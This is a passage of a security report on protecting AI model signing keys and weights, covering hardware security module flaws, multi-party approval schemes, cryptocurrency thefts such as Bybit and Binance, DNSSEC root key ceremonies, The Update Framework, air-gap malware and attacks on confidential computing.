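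In 2019 two researchers from Ledger Donjon, the security team of a French company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, attacked a commercial HSM whose maker they did not name. They used the maker's development kit to run code inside their own unit and found memory errors in how it handled commands. These errors would let an attacker who could send commands to the module over the network, without logging in, take it over and read out every key. A second flaw, in the check on firmware updates, let the researchers install altered firmware that survived later updates. The maker fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them. An intruder on a release system has the network access this attack needed, so an intruder who begins by misusing a key might later be able to extract it.

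EUCLEAK required physical possession. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, recovered keys from an Infineon security chip by measuring its electromagnetic emissions while it signed. The signature scheme, ECDSA, uses a fresh secret number *k* for each signature and produces two public values, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* · *sk*) mod *n*

and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to find *sk*. The chip took slightly different amounts of time to compute *k*⁻¹ depending on the numbers involved, and the emissions revealed the timing. The best-known affected product was the YubiKey, a login device, but Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) warned that the company's small HSM, the YubiHSM 2, might be vulnerable too. Roche's laboratory estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and had come through about 80 certification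 evaluations, according to a passage that a reader quoted under Schneier's post *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024).

More recent work has undermined a simpler protection, the limit on wrong PINs. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* reported physical attacks on the security modules in AMD and some Intel computers. Researchers bypassed the lockout, which cut the time needed to guess a PIN from years to days. These modules are cheaper than a dedicated HSM, but developers use them to protect laptops and servers.

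ROCA is the most worrying of these flaws for a developer that keeps its module in a guarded room, because a guard cannot stop an attack that needs only the public key. Nor could a guard help if somebody broke the signature algorithm itself, a possibility that *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) examines after an NSA warning. The room is a good defence against EUCLEAK, at least until an insider or a courier is alone with the device.

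Hardware also protects only the keys stored in it. Keystone, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, used a secret key to let buyers check that their device was genuine. In October 2026 it disclosed that attackers had obtained this key by breaking into a website (The Hacker News, *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key*, 2026). Counterfeit wallets could then pass the check.

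### Limiting misuse

A developer can start by keeping separate signing keys for test models, released models and software, and allowing each client to use only one of them. The machines that check signatures must enforce the same limits, which Microsoft's system failed to do. The software key needs particular care in a company that follows the SL5 draft. Only signed code may run next to the most sensitive weights there, so an attacker who can get a program signed is much closer to stealing them.

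A rate limit caps the number of signatures per day, but it does almost nothing against an attacker who needs only one signature on one altered model. On the evening of 10 July 2011, one DigiNotar server issued 198 fake certificates in four hours. A limit would have cut that to a handful, but the first fake certificate the intruder obtained that day was already for Google's sites.

Replacing keys often limits how long a stolen key is useful. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests automatic replacement, for instance every month, whereas the key in the Microsoft case was about seven years old. Replacement works only if the machines that check signatures stop accepting the old key, so a developer also has to re-sign any older models it still uses. Replacement offers little protection against an intruder on the release system, who can use the new key as easily as the old one.

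The most useful addition is a public log of signatures. Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of such logs for website certificates, after the DigiNotar affair. Certificate authorities submit each certificate to public logs designed so that nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. Major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of submission, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. An AI developer could do the same with the hashes of its models. Serving machines would load a file only if its signature was valid and its hash was in the log, and staff would compare the log with the list of planned releases. If a thief signed a file on his own computer, the serving machines would reject it unless he also logged its hash, which would expose the forgery to staff.

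Someone has to make the comparison promptly, though. DigiNotar's automated test, which checked its certificates against office records, led staff to the first fakes. But the test had been out of order, and by the time it was working again on 19 July, the intruder had been issuing certificates for nine days.

If an attacker alters a model before the release system computes its hash, as happened with software in the 2020 attack on the company SolarWinds, the signing request still comes from the expected server on the expected day, for a release that everyone has approved. The module receives only the hash, so it cannot judge whether the file should be signed. Checking the log against expected releases, even promptly, cannot expose the change either, because staff expect to find that release in the log.

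## Approval by several people or keys

A rule of this kind requires approval from *k* of *n* named people or keys, for instance three of five. It stops an intruder only if nobody can produce an acceptable signature without the required approvals. DigiNotar required two people to approve each request, but the rule failed in 2011 because the company's signing module also signed requests that had never reached those two people. Engineers have three main ways to build such a rule.

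### Three ways to require several keys

Suppose a developer names five approvers and wants three of them to agree before the serving machines load a model file with hash *h*. The most direct method is a multi-signature scheme, in which each approver has a separate key pair. Every serving machine stores the five public keys and the required number of signatures, three.

1. Each approver who agrees signs *h* with their own secret key.
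2. The release system sends out the model together with the signatures it has collected.
3. Each serving machine checks the signatures, counts the valid ones from different approvers, and loads the file if there are at least three.

The signatures also show who approved. The single point of failure is the rule on the serving machines, because an intruder who can change the list of public keys, or lower the number of required signatures from three to one, can bypass the requirement for three approvers. The code that counts signatures can also fail by accident. In November 2017 a user triggered a flaw that deleted code shared by hundreds of multi-signature wallets from the software company Parity. Their owners could no longer approve anything, and more than 500,000 ether, then worth about $150 million, remained frozen.

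In a threshold signature scheme there is only one public key, and each approver holds a share of the matching secret key. The approvers compute partial signatures that combine into one. The arithmetic is easiest to see with RSA, where a signature is *s* = *h*^*sk* mod *N*, and with a rule that all of three approvers must take part. Split the key into three numbers so that *sk* = *a* + *b* + *c*, and give one to each approver. They compute *h*^*a*, *h*^*b* and *h*^*c* on their own devices, and the release system multiplies the results:

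*h*^*a* × *h*^*b* × *h*^*c* = *h*^(*a*+*b*+*c*) = *h*^*sk* = *s* (mod *N*)

The product is an ordinary signature, and no device holds *sk* at any point during signing. Schemes that require three of five approvers divide the key in a more complex way but combine partial results similarly. The serving machines need no code to count approvals, but the signature does not show which approvers took part, so the developer needs a separate record.

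The key is vulnerable when it is created, because if one machine generates *sk* and then divides it, whoever controls that machine has the whole key. Some protocols avoid this by having the approvers' devices generate their shares jointly. The software is also a shared weakness. In 2023 the custody company Fireblocks disclosed flaws in several widely used threshold-signature programs, which could let an attacker who controlled one participant recover the whole key.

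Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, also divides the key but puts it back together before use. For a three-of-five rule, the dealer picks two random numbers *a* and *b* and forms the curve

*f*(*x*) = *sk* + *ax* + *bx*²

The first approver gets *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Any three of these points determine the curve, and so its value at zero, which is the key *sk*. If *f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*², the first three shares are 12, 23 and 40, and those approvers recover the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Real schemes do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so any two shares are consistent with every possible key and reveal nothing about the actual one.

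To sign, three approvers enter their shares into one machine, which rebuilds *sk*, uses it and should then erase it. An intruder on that machine gets the entire key and can sign without the approvers from then on. Secret sharing therefore works well for storing a backup that somebody may need once in several years, preferably on a machine with no network connection, but poorly for approving weekly releases.

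### What three of five is worth

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker controls any one approver, whether by hacking their device or by recruiting them. If the approvers are independent, the chance that the attacker controls at least *k* of *n* is

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* approvers out of *n*. For three of five with *p* = 0.1:

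P = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

This is almost twelve times better than relying on one approver. But the approvers usually learn what they are approving from the same web page or program. Suppose an attacker has a 0.05 chance of taking over that screen and showing everyone a harmless request while their devices sign a different one. The total risk becomes

P = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

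and most of it now has nothing to do with the approvers. The table compares several rules. Its last column gives the chance that the owner cannot sign, if each key has a 0.05 chance of being lost or out of reach.

| Rule | Attacker controls enough approvers | With a shared screen | Owner cannot sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.077 | 0.007 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
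| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.050 | 0.23 |

With a shared screen, requiring all five approvals reduces the risk only from 0.058 to 0.050, and it raises the chance of being locked out from about one in 860 to almost one in four. The probabilities are illustrative, but any plausible ones give the same pattern. Once the approvers share a weakness, requiring more of them reduces availability and adds very little security.

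### Ronin and Bybit

Cryptocurrency firms have tested these schemes harder than anyone else. A valid signature there moves money immediately and usually irreversibly, and because transfers appear on a public ledger, large losses are hard to hide. North Korean state hackers caused several of the worst losses.

Ronin was a bridge that moved money between the Ethereum blockchain and the online game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators. Sky Mavis, the company that made the game, ran four of them. Another belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021, Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022, intruders who had broken into Sky Mavis used its four keys and the leftover permission to approve withdrawals of about $620 million.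 The company found out six days later, when a user could not withdraw money.

One break-in at Sky Mavis was enough to compromise five of the nine validators, so the bridge was about as safe as that one company. If the validators had been independent, each with a 0.1 chance of compromise, the chance of losing at least five would have been about 0.0009. Sky Mavis first responded by raising the requirement from five signatures to eight. That would have stopped this theft, but two unavailable validators could then halt every withdrawal. Giving the keys to organisations with separate staff and networks deals more directly with the validators' shared exposure to one break-in.

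The exchange Bybit lost more despite a better arrangement, in which different people approved transfers on separate signing devices. Nobody stole their keys. In February 2025 they approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets, shown on a page from Safe, an outside supplier of multi-signature software. Attackers had hacked a Safe developer's computer and altered the page to mislead Bybit's approvers specifically. The transaction that reached the signing devices gave the attackers control of the wallet, but the devices displayed it as code that was hard for a person to interpret. Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (crypto research regulation lab, 2026, *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack*).

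Bybit's loss corresponds to the 0.05 term in the calculation. All the approvers were honest and their signatures were valid. One more approver looking at the same page would probably have signed too.

### Binance and the absence of approvers

On 29 October 2026 attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The published evidence does not support counting this as a third failure of multi-party approval.

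Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked, and said the attacker had probably used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service and submit withdrawals from there. A fuller account followed on 3 November. According to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, Binance had stopped 57 North Korean attempts during the year. One succeeded in September, when an engineer downloaded an assignment during a fake job interview. The intruders spread to two more devices, reached the wallet tools by 29 October, and used stolen staff credentials to send the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, through the company's internal signing service. North Korea denies involvement.

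Neither account mentions several people approving the withdrawals, and there may have been nobody to approve them. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep part of their money in "hot" wallets, which pay customers without human involvement. One of the Binance wallets had made 18.9 million outgoing transactions. Binance may have divided its keys among several machines, as many exchanges do, but machines that all sign whatever one service submits give no more protection than a single machine.

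The theft is therefore closer to DigiNotar than to Bybit, because an intruder on a trusted system got it to sign with an intact key. It shows what can happen when signing needs no human approval, but it is little evidence of how well such approval works. An exchange could not ask people to approve millions of payments, but it could ask them to approve unusually large ones. A developer that releases a few models a week could require human approval for every release.

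In both the Bybit and Binance thefts, the signature that led to the largest loss authorised a change in who controlled a wallet. Donnelly describes how Binance's systems signed an instruction that put its largest Ethereum wallet under the attacker's rules, after which about $2.5 billion left in one transaction. Replacing the wallet's key would not have cancelled the instruction. At an AI developer, the equivalent is a change to the approvers' public keys or to the number of signatures that the serving machines require. A bad change to the keys lets through every later file the attacker signs, whereas a bad release approval lets through only one. Such changes should need more approvals than a release does, and perhaps a waiting period during which any approver can object.

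Greig reports that Binance also lost time because its staff had to work out during the attack how to revoke access and authorisations. Approval rules can also cause delays if stopping something takes as many signatures as starting it. A developer could let any one approver block a release or withdraw it from the serving machines, but require several to restore it. A single compromised approver could then cause an outage, so the developer might require a second person to confirm the block within a few hours.

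### What approvers of a model should check

Bybit's approvers could have recognised that the transaction was wrong if they had seen the real one in plain words. Approvers of a model cannot check its weights by reading them. A one-terabyte file that uses two bytes per weight contains 500 billion numbers, which would take almost 16,000 years to read at one per second. Reading them would also reveal nothing, because a weight has no meaning by itself and the weights that produce a backdoor look like all the others.

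Approvers can only check facts about the file, and its hash ties those facts together:

- The hash of the file that is waiting for release.
- The hash of the file that the safety and security testers examined. If the two differ, the tests were of another model.
- The hash that the training system recorded when it produced the file.
- The version, the destination and the signing key, which should match a release that the approver already knew about from another source.

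Two machines beside the weight store, run by different administrators, can each compute the first hash and sign the result. The approvers should not compute it on their own laptops, because each laptop would then hold a copy of the weights that a thief could steal. They instead receive the two signed results on separate devices, by a route that bypasses the release system. Otherwise, an intruder on that system could supply both the altered file and a matching "expected" hash.

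The signing device should compare all 64 hexadecimal characters of the SHA-256 hash, because people in a hurry compare only the first few. An attacker can make small changes to a file until the first eight characters of its hash match the genuine ones. This takes about four billion attempts on average, a modest amount of work for a computer. The device should also display the release details in words and sign exactly the statement it displays.

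Giving each approver a separate device reduces the risk. If each of the five approvers has their own screen, and an attacker has an independent 0.05 chance of taking over each screen, the chance of defeating a given approver rises from 0.1 to 0.145. But the attacker still has to defeat three approvers, so the total risk falls from 0.058 to about 0.024. This improvement depends on independence, so it would not apply to five copies of one product that fetch their updates from one website. For the links between a developer's sites, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. The same reasoning applies to approvers' devices.

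A plain three-of-five rule has a further drawback when approvers have different expertise. If only two of the five understand the test results, the other three can approve a release that neither of the two has looked at. The developer could instead name two people from each of three teams, say training, testing and security, and require one approval from each team. With the same *p* = 0.1, the chance that an attacker controls somebody in all three teams is

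P = (1 − 0.9²)³ = 0.19³ ≈ 0.0069

This is slightly better than three of five, and no release can skip a team. The chance of being unable to sign rises from 0.001 to about 0.007, because two absences in the same team can stop a release. Giving each team a different check also makes it harder for an approver to assume someone else has done the work, which was Sagan's worry about adding guards.

These checks confirm only that the released file is the one the developer trained and tested, so they do not catch poisoned training data.

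### Dual authorisation in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, a rule taken from a US government catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to list these actions, with emphasis on operations that involve the most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. For an operation on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, someone cleared to the highest of the draft's five levels of staff vetting. The draft justifies two-person approval partly on the grounds that a private company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can. Two authorised people must also be in the protected rooms at all times, and anyone below the top vetting level needs a continuous escort.

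The draft permits two kinds of technical enforcement, "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows". Under split knowledge, no single person holds enough of a key to act. A workflow can mean a program that waits for two people to click "approve", and an intruder who controls that program, or bypasses it as DigiNotar's intruder did, can act without either person's approval. For signing keys, where all three cryptographic methods are available, a developer has little reason to use a workflow instead. It is harder to make reading or copying weights depend on a signature, because the machines that run a model need the weights all day.

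A two-person rule also weakens as more people become eligible. If exactly two people can approve, and an attacker has a 0.1 chance of controlling each, the chance of controlling both is 0.01. If any two of twenty employees can approve, the chance of controlling at least two is about 0.61. The custodian requirement lowers this to about 0.23 if three of the twenty are custodians, because the attacker then needs one of them and one other person. Better vetting of the custodians would lower it further.

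Those figures are in tension with another suggestion in the draft, to rotate the duty so that the same two people do not have time to collude, because rotation needs a larger pool. A developer can get some of the benefits of both by keeping the full list long but making only a few people eligible each week, chosen at random and late enough that an attacker cannot prepare.

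## Signing on machines cut off from any network

A quorum of approvers protects a key best when nobody can reach the signing device without them. DigiNotar's intruder reached the signing device over the network. An air gap closes that route by leaving the machine with no network connection to the outside. Staff carry each request in and the signature out by hand, so a remote intruder has to slip a false request or malware into what they carry.

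### The internet's root key

The best-documented offline signing protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers, and every signature leads back through a chain of keys to one root key. PTI, an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, looks after the root key as part of a set of duties known as IANA. It uses the key about four times a year, in guarded buildings in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Verisign holds a second key, which signs the top level of DNS every day. The root key signs only the list of keys, and each session covers one quarter.

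IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) and PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) set out the steps:

1. Verisign puts the public keys for the coming quarter into a file, the signing request, and sends it to IANA. It does this a month or two ahead, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
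2. IANA staff compute the request's SHA-256 hash and confirm it with Verisign by a second path, such as a phone call. An intruder who swapped the file on its way would have to control the call as well.
3. On the day, staff take a hardware security module out of its safe, and three officers activate it with smartcards. Staff carry the request to the signing computer on removable media.
4. The computer checks the signatures inside the request and looks for a cryptographic link to Verisign's previous one. Alternatively, a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads the hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker.
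5. The module signs. Staff copy the result onto removable media, deactivate the module and send the signatures to Verisign, which checks them against the public root key.

Using the key takes at least seven people in four roles.

| Role | People needed | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Half of the access to the safe room |
| Internal witness | 1 | The other half |
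| Safe controllers | 2 | One knows the combination of the safe with the modules, the other that of the safe with the smartcards |
| Crypto officers | 3 of 7 | Each has a physical key to a deposit box that holds their smartcard |

PTI chose these numbers so that, if 5 per cent of its trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding enough of them to misuse the key would be below one in a million. A rough calculation agrees. Suppose two people can fill each of the four staff posts. The chance that at least one of a pair is dishonest is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.0038. If everyone is independent,

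P ≈ 0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.0000003

or one in three million. But the four staff members all work for PTI or ICANN. An attacker who controlled all the staff posts through their employer would need only the officers, and the chance would rise to about one in 270. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* therefore requires officers from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign. Both buildings are in the United States, however, so one government has legal power over both, which a dishonesty rate for individuals leaves out.

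Outsiders can check much of what happens at a signing ceremony. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the logs of the computer and the module, and a copy of the computer's operating system with its hash. According to IANA (2026), auditors have reported no exceptions in sixteen consecutive audits. They check whether staff follow the procedure, which is easier to establish than whether the procedure would stop a state-level attacker.

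### Planning around a slow key

The owners of an offline key cannot sign at short notice, so they have to sign in advance for events that may never happen. During the pandemic, when travel was difficult, staff twice signed the keys for three calendar quarters in one session, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. In August 2026 they signed several alternative sets of keys, so that Verisign could replace the root key as planned, postpone the replacement or reverse it without waiting for another ceremony.

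That replacement took two and a half years. ICANN had already abandoned a key from 2023 because its modules were reaching the end of their life, according to ICANN slides on the site of NOG.fi, a Finnish forum for network engineers. Staff generated the next key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. Computers that update automatically must see a new root key for 30 days before they trust it. Before the switch, ICANN found that more than 95 per cent of those reporting data had adopted the new key. Some systems still had trouble, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

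In an emergency, PTI can publish an interim key within 48 hours, but it does not control the computers that must accept it. An AI developer runs its own serving machines, so it could replace a root key much faster.

### Offline root keys and online working keys

Software companies face the same problem as the DNS. Signing with an offline key is too slow for daily releases, but an online key is easier to steal or misuse. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) found in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that existing update systems had little or no defence once an attacker obtained a key. Their ideas went into The Update Framework (TUF), which uses separate keys for four kinds of statement.

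| Key | What it signs | Recommended place | What a thief gains from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that clients should accept | Offline, with several holders | With enough root keys, he can appoint his own keys and deliver any file |
| Targets | The hashes of approved files | Offline | Nothing until he also has the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists of files | Offline | Nothing until he also has the timestamp key |
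| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | Online | He can keep clients on an old release |

The thief also needs to control the server or the connection to it, since otherwise the forgeries never reach a client. Even the weakest attack, which leaves clients with an old release, matters for an AI developer because the old model may have a known flaw that the new one fixes.

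Python's *PEP 458*, a plan for the public index of Python software, does not keep all its keys in the recommended places. Programmers upload packages at all hours and expect them to be available immediately, so the keys that approve individual files have to be online, together with the snapshot and timestamp keys. Even if an HSM held these online keys, an intruder on the server that uses them could deliver malicious packages until the offline root revoked them or the offline statements expired.

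To revoke a key, the root holders sign a new root file that leaves it out. A client accepts the new file only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it. If the old threshold was two and the new one is three, the file needs two signatures from the old set and three from the new. An intruder who controls the server can still withhold the file, and clients will then trust the stolen key until their current root file expires. A 90-day expiry could give the intruder almost three months, while a one-week expiry would require the root holders to sign a new file every week. TUF does not suit air-gapped machines, as Bouncy Castle's *Keymaster TUF Love* warns, because clients must be able to fetch fresh statements. Staff would have to carry root files into any isolated serving enclave by hand.

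Revocation fails if an attacker obtains enough root keys. The TUF specification calls safe recovery from this "nearly impossible" because the attacker may already have put malware on the clients.

The software and its setup can undo the separation. Older versions of one TUF program could count a single person's signature twice if the list of keys contained the same key under two identifiers, according to Miggo's *GHSA-3633-5h82-39pq*. Foundries.io, which supplies software for connected devices, creates each customer's first root key online and used to send it by email. *Offline Factory TUF Keys* explains that customers take the root offline by replacing that key with one they generate themselves. Moving the first key to a safe would not help, because anyone who had read the email would still have a copy.

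### Malware that crosses an air gap

The most famous case is Stuxnet, which an antivirus company in Belarus discovered in June 2010. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) says its makers wanted to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the operators. The target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection. Most experts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it.

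An early version of Stuxnet, already circulating in November 2007, spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that it infected any such files on a USB drive plugged into an infected computer. Engineers had to move project files to the isolated machines to do their work, so the plant could not keep out the type of file that carried the malware. Later versions also used several Windows zero-days. Kevin Hogan of the security company Symantec told iTnews, in *Stuxnet dissected*, that he could only guess how the infected drive entered the plant, but that someone had probably tricked a worker into using it.

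Stuxnet also exploited stolen signing keys. Windows trusted drivers, the programs that control hardware, if they had a valid company signature, and a Stuxnet driver from January 2010 had a genuine one from the Taiwanese chip maker Realtek. Revoking one stolen key does little against an attacker who has another. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas, VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, almost six months later, and a Stuxnet driver with a valid signature from a second company, JMicron, appeared the next day.

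The Slovak security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware for air-gapped networks in 2021. SecurityWeek reported that all of them used USB drives and attacked Windows, and that four had appeared in 2020. All 17 were used for espionage, according to Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage*. The count covers only malware that investigators happened to find, and isolated machines do not send reports to antivirus companies.

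A later case shows the usual method. In October 2024 the same company described how a group called GoldenJackal had spied on a South Asian embassy in Belarus and a European government organisation. The malware waited on an internet-connected computer for a USB drive, then copied itself onto the drive disguised as a folder. When an employee opened the folder on an isolated machine, the malware collected information and hid it on the drive. When the drive was plugged back into the first computer, the malware sent the information to the attackers.

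A forger may not need a way to get data out of an offline machine, as a spy does, because staff will carry the signature out for him. Malware on the signing computer could replace the approved model's hash with another. A second computer outside can catch this by checking the signature against the expected hash. That check will pass if the malware requests two signatures, one for the approved model, and hides the extra one on the drive. The signing module's log should then show two signatures where the script allows one, but a witness has to count them to notice.

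An attacker has fewer places to hide anything when the data moving on and off the machine is less varied. A hash is 64 characters long, so the staff could type it in or scan it as a QR code, and bring the signature out the same way. A flaw in the QR code reader could still let malware in, but a QR code holds less than three kilobytes, compared with gigabytes on a USB drive.

### Leaks through radio waves and sound

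Data can also leave an isolated computer without being carried out on a drive. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have written malware that varies the speed of a cooling fan to send up to 900 bits an hour to a nearby phone. They have also used radio emissions from a power supply to send about 1,000 bits a second over two metres. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second to send, and a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years.

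Both methods require malware already on the isolated machine and a receiver nearby. Malware on the signing computer cannot read a key that stays inside a module, so it could leak little more than PINs and logs. Banning phones from the room is an easy precaution, but the USB drive is a more pressing concern for a developer.

### Fitting a ceremony to model releases

The module needs only the hash, so carrying in the whole file is optional. With the whole file, the offline computer can compute the hash itself, and the developer does not have to rely on a result from elsewhere. But copying a terabyte at 400 megabytes a second takes about 42 minutes each time and puts another copy of the weights on a drive that somebody could steal. Carrying only the hash avoids both problems, so the offline computer should normally receive the hash with signed results from the two machines beside the weight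 store.

Offline signing is harder to sustain when releases are frequent. IANA scheduled four hours for its August 2026 ceremony, and using the key takes at least seven people. At three releases a week, a developer's staff would spend 84 person-hours a week on ceremonies of that size. Staff under pressure will be tempted to leave the smartcards in the module, or to connect a cable and let a script feed in the requests. The connected module is then online again, and the danger is greater because everybody believes it is offline.

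Dividing keys as The Update Framework (TUF) does would let a developer keep its root keys offline without holding a signing ceremony for every release. The root keyholders could meet once a quarter to sign a list of approvers' public keys and the number of approvals each release needs. Approvers would then sign individual models on online devices. An attacker who compromised enough approvers could release bad models until the root keyholders revoked those approvers' keys, but could not become a permanent approver. The developer could still hold an offline ceremony for its few most important models.

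Neither arrangement helps if an intruder changes the weights before anyone computes the hash. The person on the phone will read out the hash of the altered file, the characters will match, and the witnesses will see nothing wrong. The second path is useful only if its hash comes from a separate source, so the witnesses, like the approvers, need the hash that the training system recorded.

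## Protecting model weights while they are in use

Model weights are in use all day, so a developer can't keep them on an offline computer as it could a signing key that staff need for only a few hours at a time. The developer can encrypt the weights in storage and on the network, but the chips that run the model need them unencrypted. Methods of calculating with encrypted numbers were still far too slow for large models in 2025, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. An intruder who controls a machine running the model can therefore try to copy the weights from its memory, however well the developer has encrypted the stored file.

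### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to hide the decrypted weights from everything else on the machine, including its operating system and the people who run it. The hardware creates a protected environment, usually called a trusted execution environment. Other software cannot read its memory, and debugging tools do not work inside it. Large models run mainly on accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, and an ordinary processor, the host, feeds them with data. A request passes through such a system as follows:

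1. The host receives the weights in encrypted form and cannot read them.
2. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which firmware and software it is running. The statement contains hashes of the code that the machine has loaded since it started.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved code. If they match, it releases the decryption key to the protected environment.
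4. The protected environment decrypts the weights and runs the model.
5. It encrypts the answer before handing it to the host, which passes it on to the user.

In the simplest design, only the accelerator can use the decryption key, and the host forwards data that it cannot read. In another design, used by Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, the host processor decrypts the weights in its own protected environment and encrypts them again for the accelerator. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the host processor and the GPU each supply an attestation, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both pass. The links between the chips are encrypted, but the GPU's own memory is not. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that access rules protect the weights there instead, because decrypting them at every read would slow the chip too much.

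RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends confidential computing for security levels SL4 and SL5, under certain conditions. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected environment must resist physical attack, generate and keep the encryption key itself, and run only code that somebody has audited and signed. Commercial hardware does not yet meet the first condition.

### Attacks on protected environments

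Two recent attacks involve tampering with a server's memory modules. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack that the team made public in October 2025, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes one from September 2026. Other researchers have broken AMD's protection with software alone, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL*.

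| Attack | Cost and access | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues | Under $1,000; physical access and control of the operating system | Took an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine; passed Nvidia's attestation while running work unprotected; took signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
| DDRop, by De Meulemeester and colleagues | $159 in parts; one brief visit and control of the host's software | Read protected memory on Intel servers; forged an Intel attestation; also defeated AMD's memory protection |
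| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | Software only | Extracted the root secret behind attestation on an older AMD server processor |
| *Mior* | Software only, from a malicious host | Read and changed protected memory on AMD servers; forged attestations |
| *SKYFALL* | Software only, with high privileges | Leaked data from protected AMD machines |

The TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). An attacker who opens one machine and steals its attestation key can sign false statements for any computer. He could take the key from a server he had bought himself, then use it to pass off his own machine to a developer's key server as a genuine protected environment. If he also had an encrypted copy of the weights, he could decrypt it.

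Chuang and colleagues describe a defence that accepts attestations only from listed processors in buildings known to be secure. A developer that owns its machines can easily compile this list. The list does not stop a relay attack, in which the key server checks a genuine machine but then sends the key to a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and that none prevented relay attacks. Keeping the key server on an isolated network makes a relay harder, because the malicious machine must then be on that network too.

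Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the weakness to physical attacks. Intel (2025) considers attacks like TEE.fail out of scope, as does AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), which promises no fix. Intel also told the TEE.fail team that no update could change how its existing processors encrypt memory. Intel's stricter optional mode helps a little against DDRop. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team read another user's protected memory only in Intel's default mode. The stricter mode does not prevent the forged attestation.

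The building that houses the servers has to provide physical protection. Guards and escorts make it harder for a rogue technician to fit a malicious device to a server, but De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that someone could also fit one while the server is in transit. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

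For a developer whose building is well guarded, the software attacks are more worrying than the physical ones because none of them requires physical access. They start from roughly the situation confidential computing is supposed to protect against, in which an intruder has already taken over the host.

### Gaps listed in the SL5 draft

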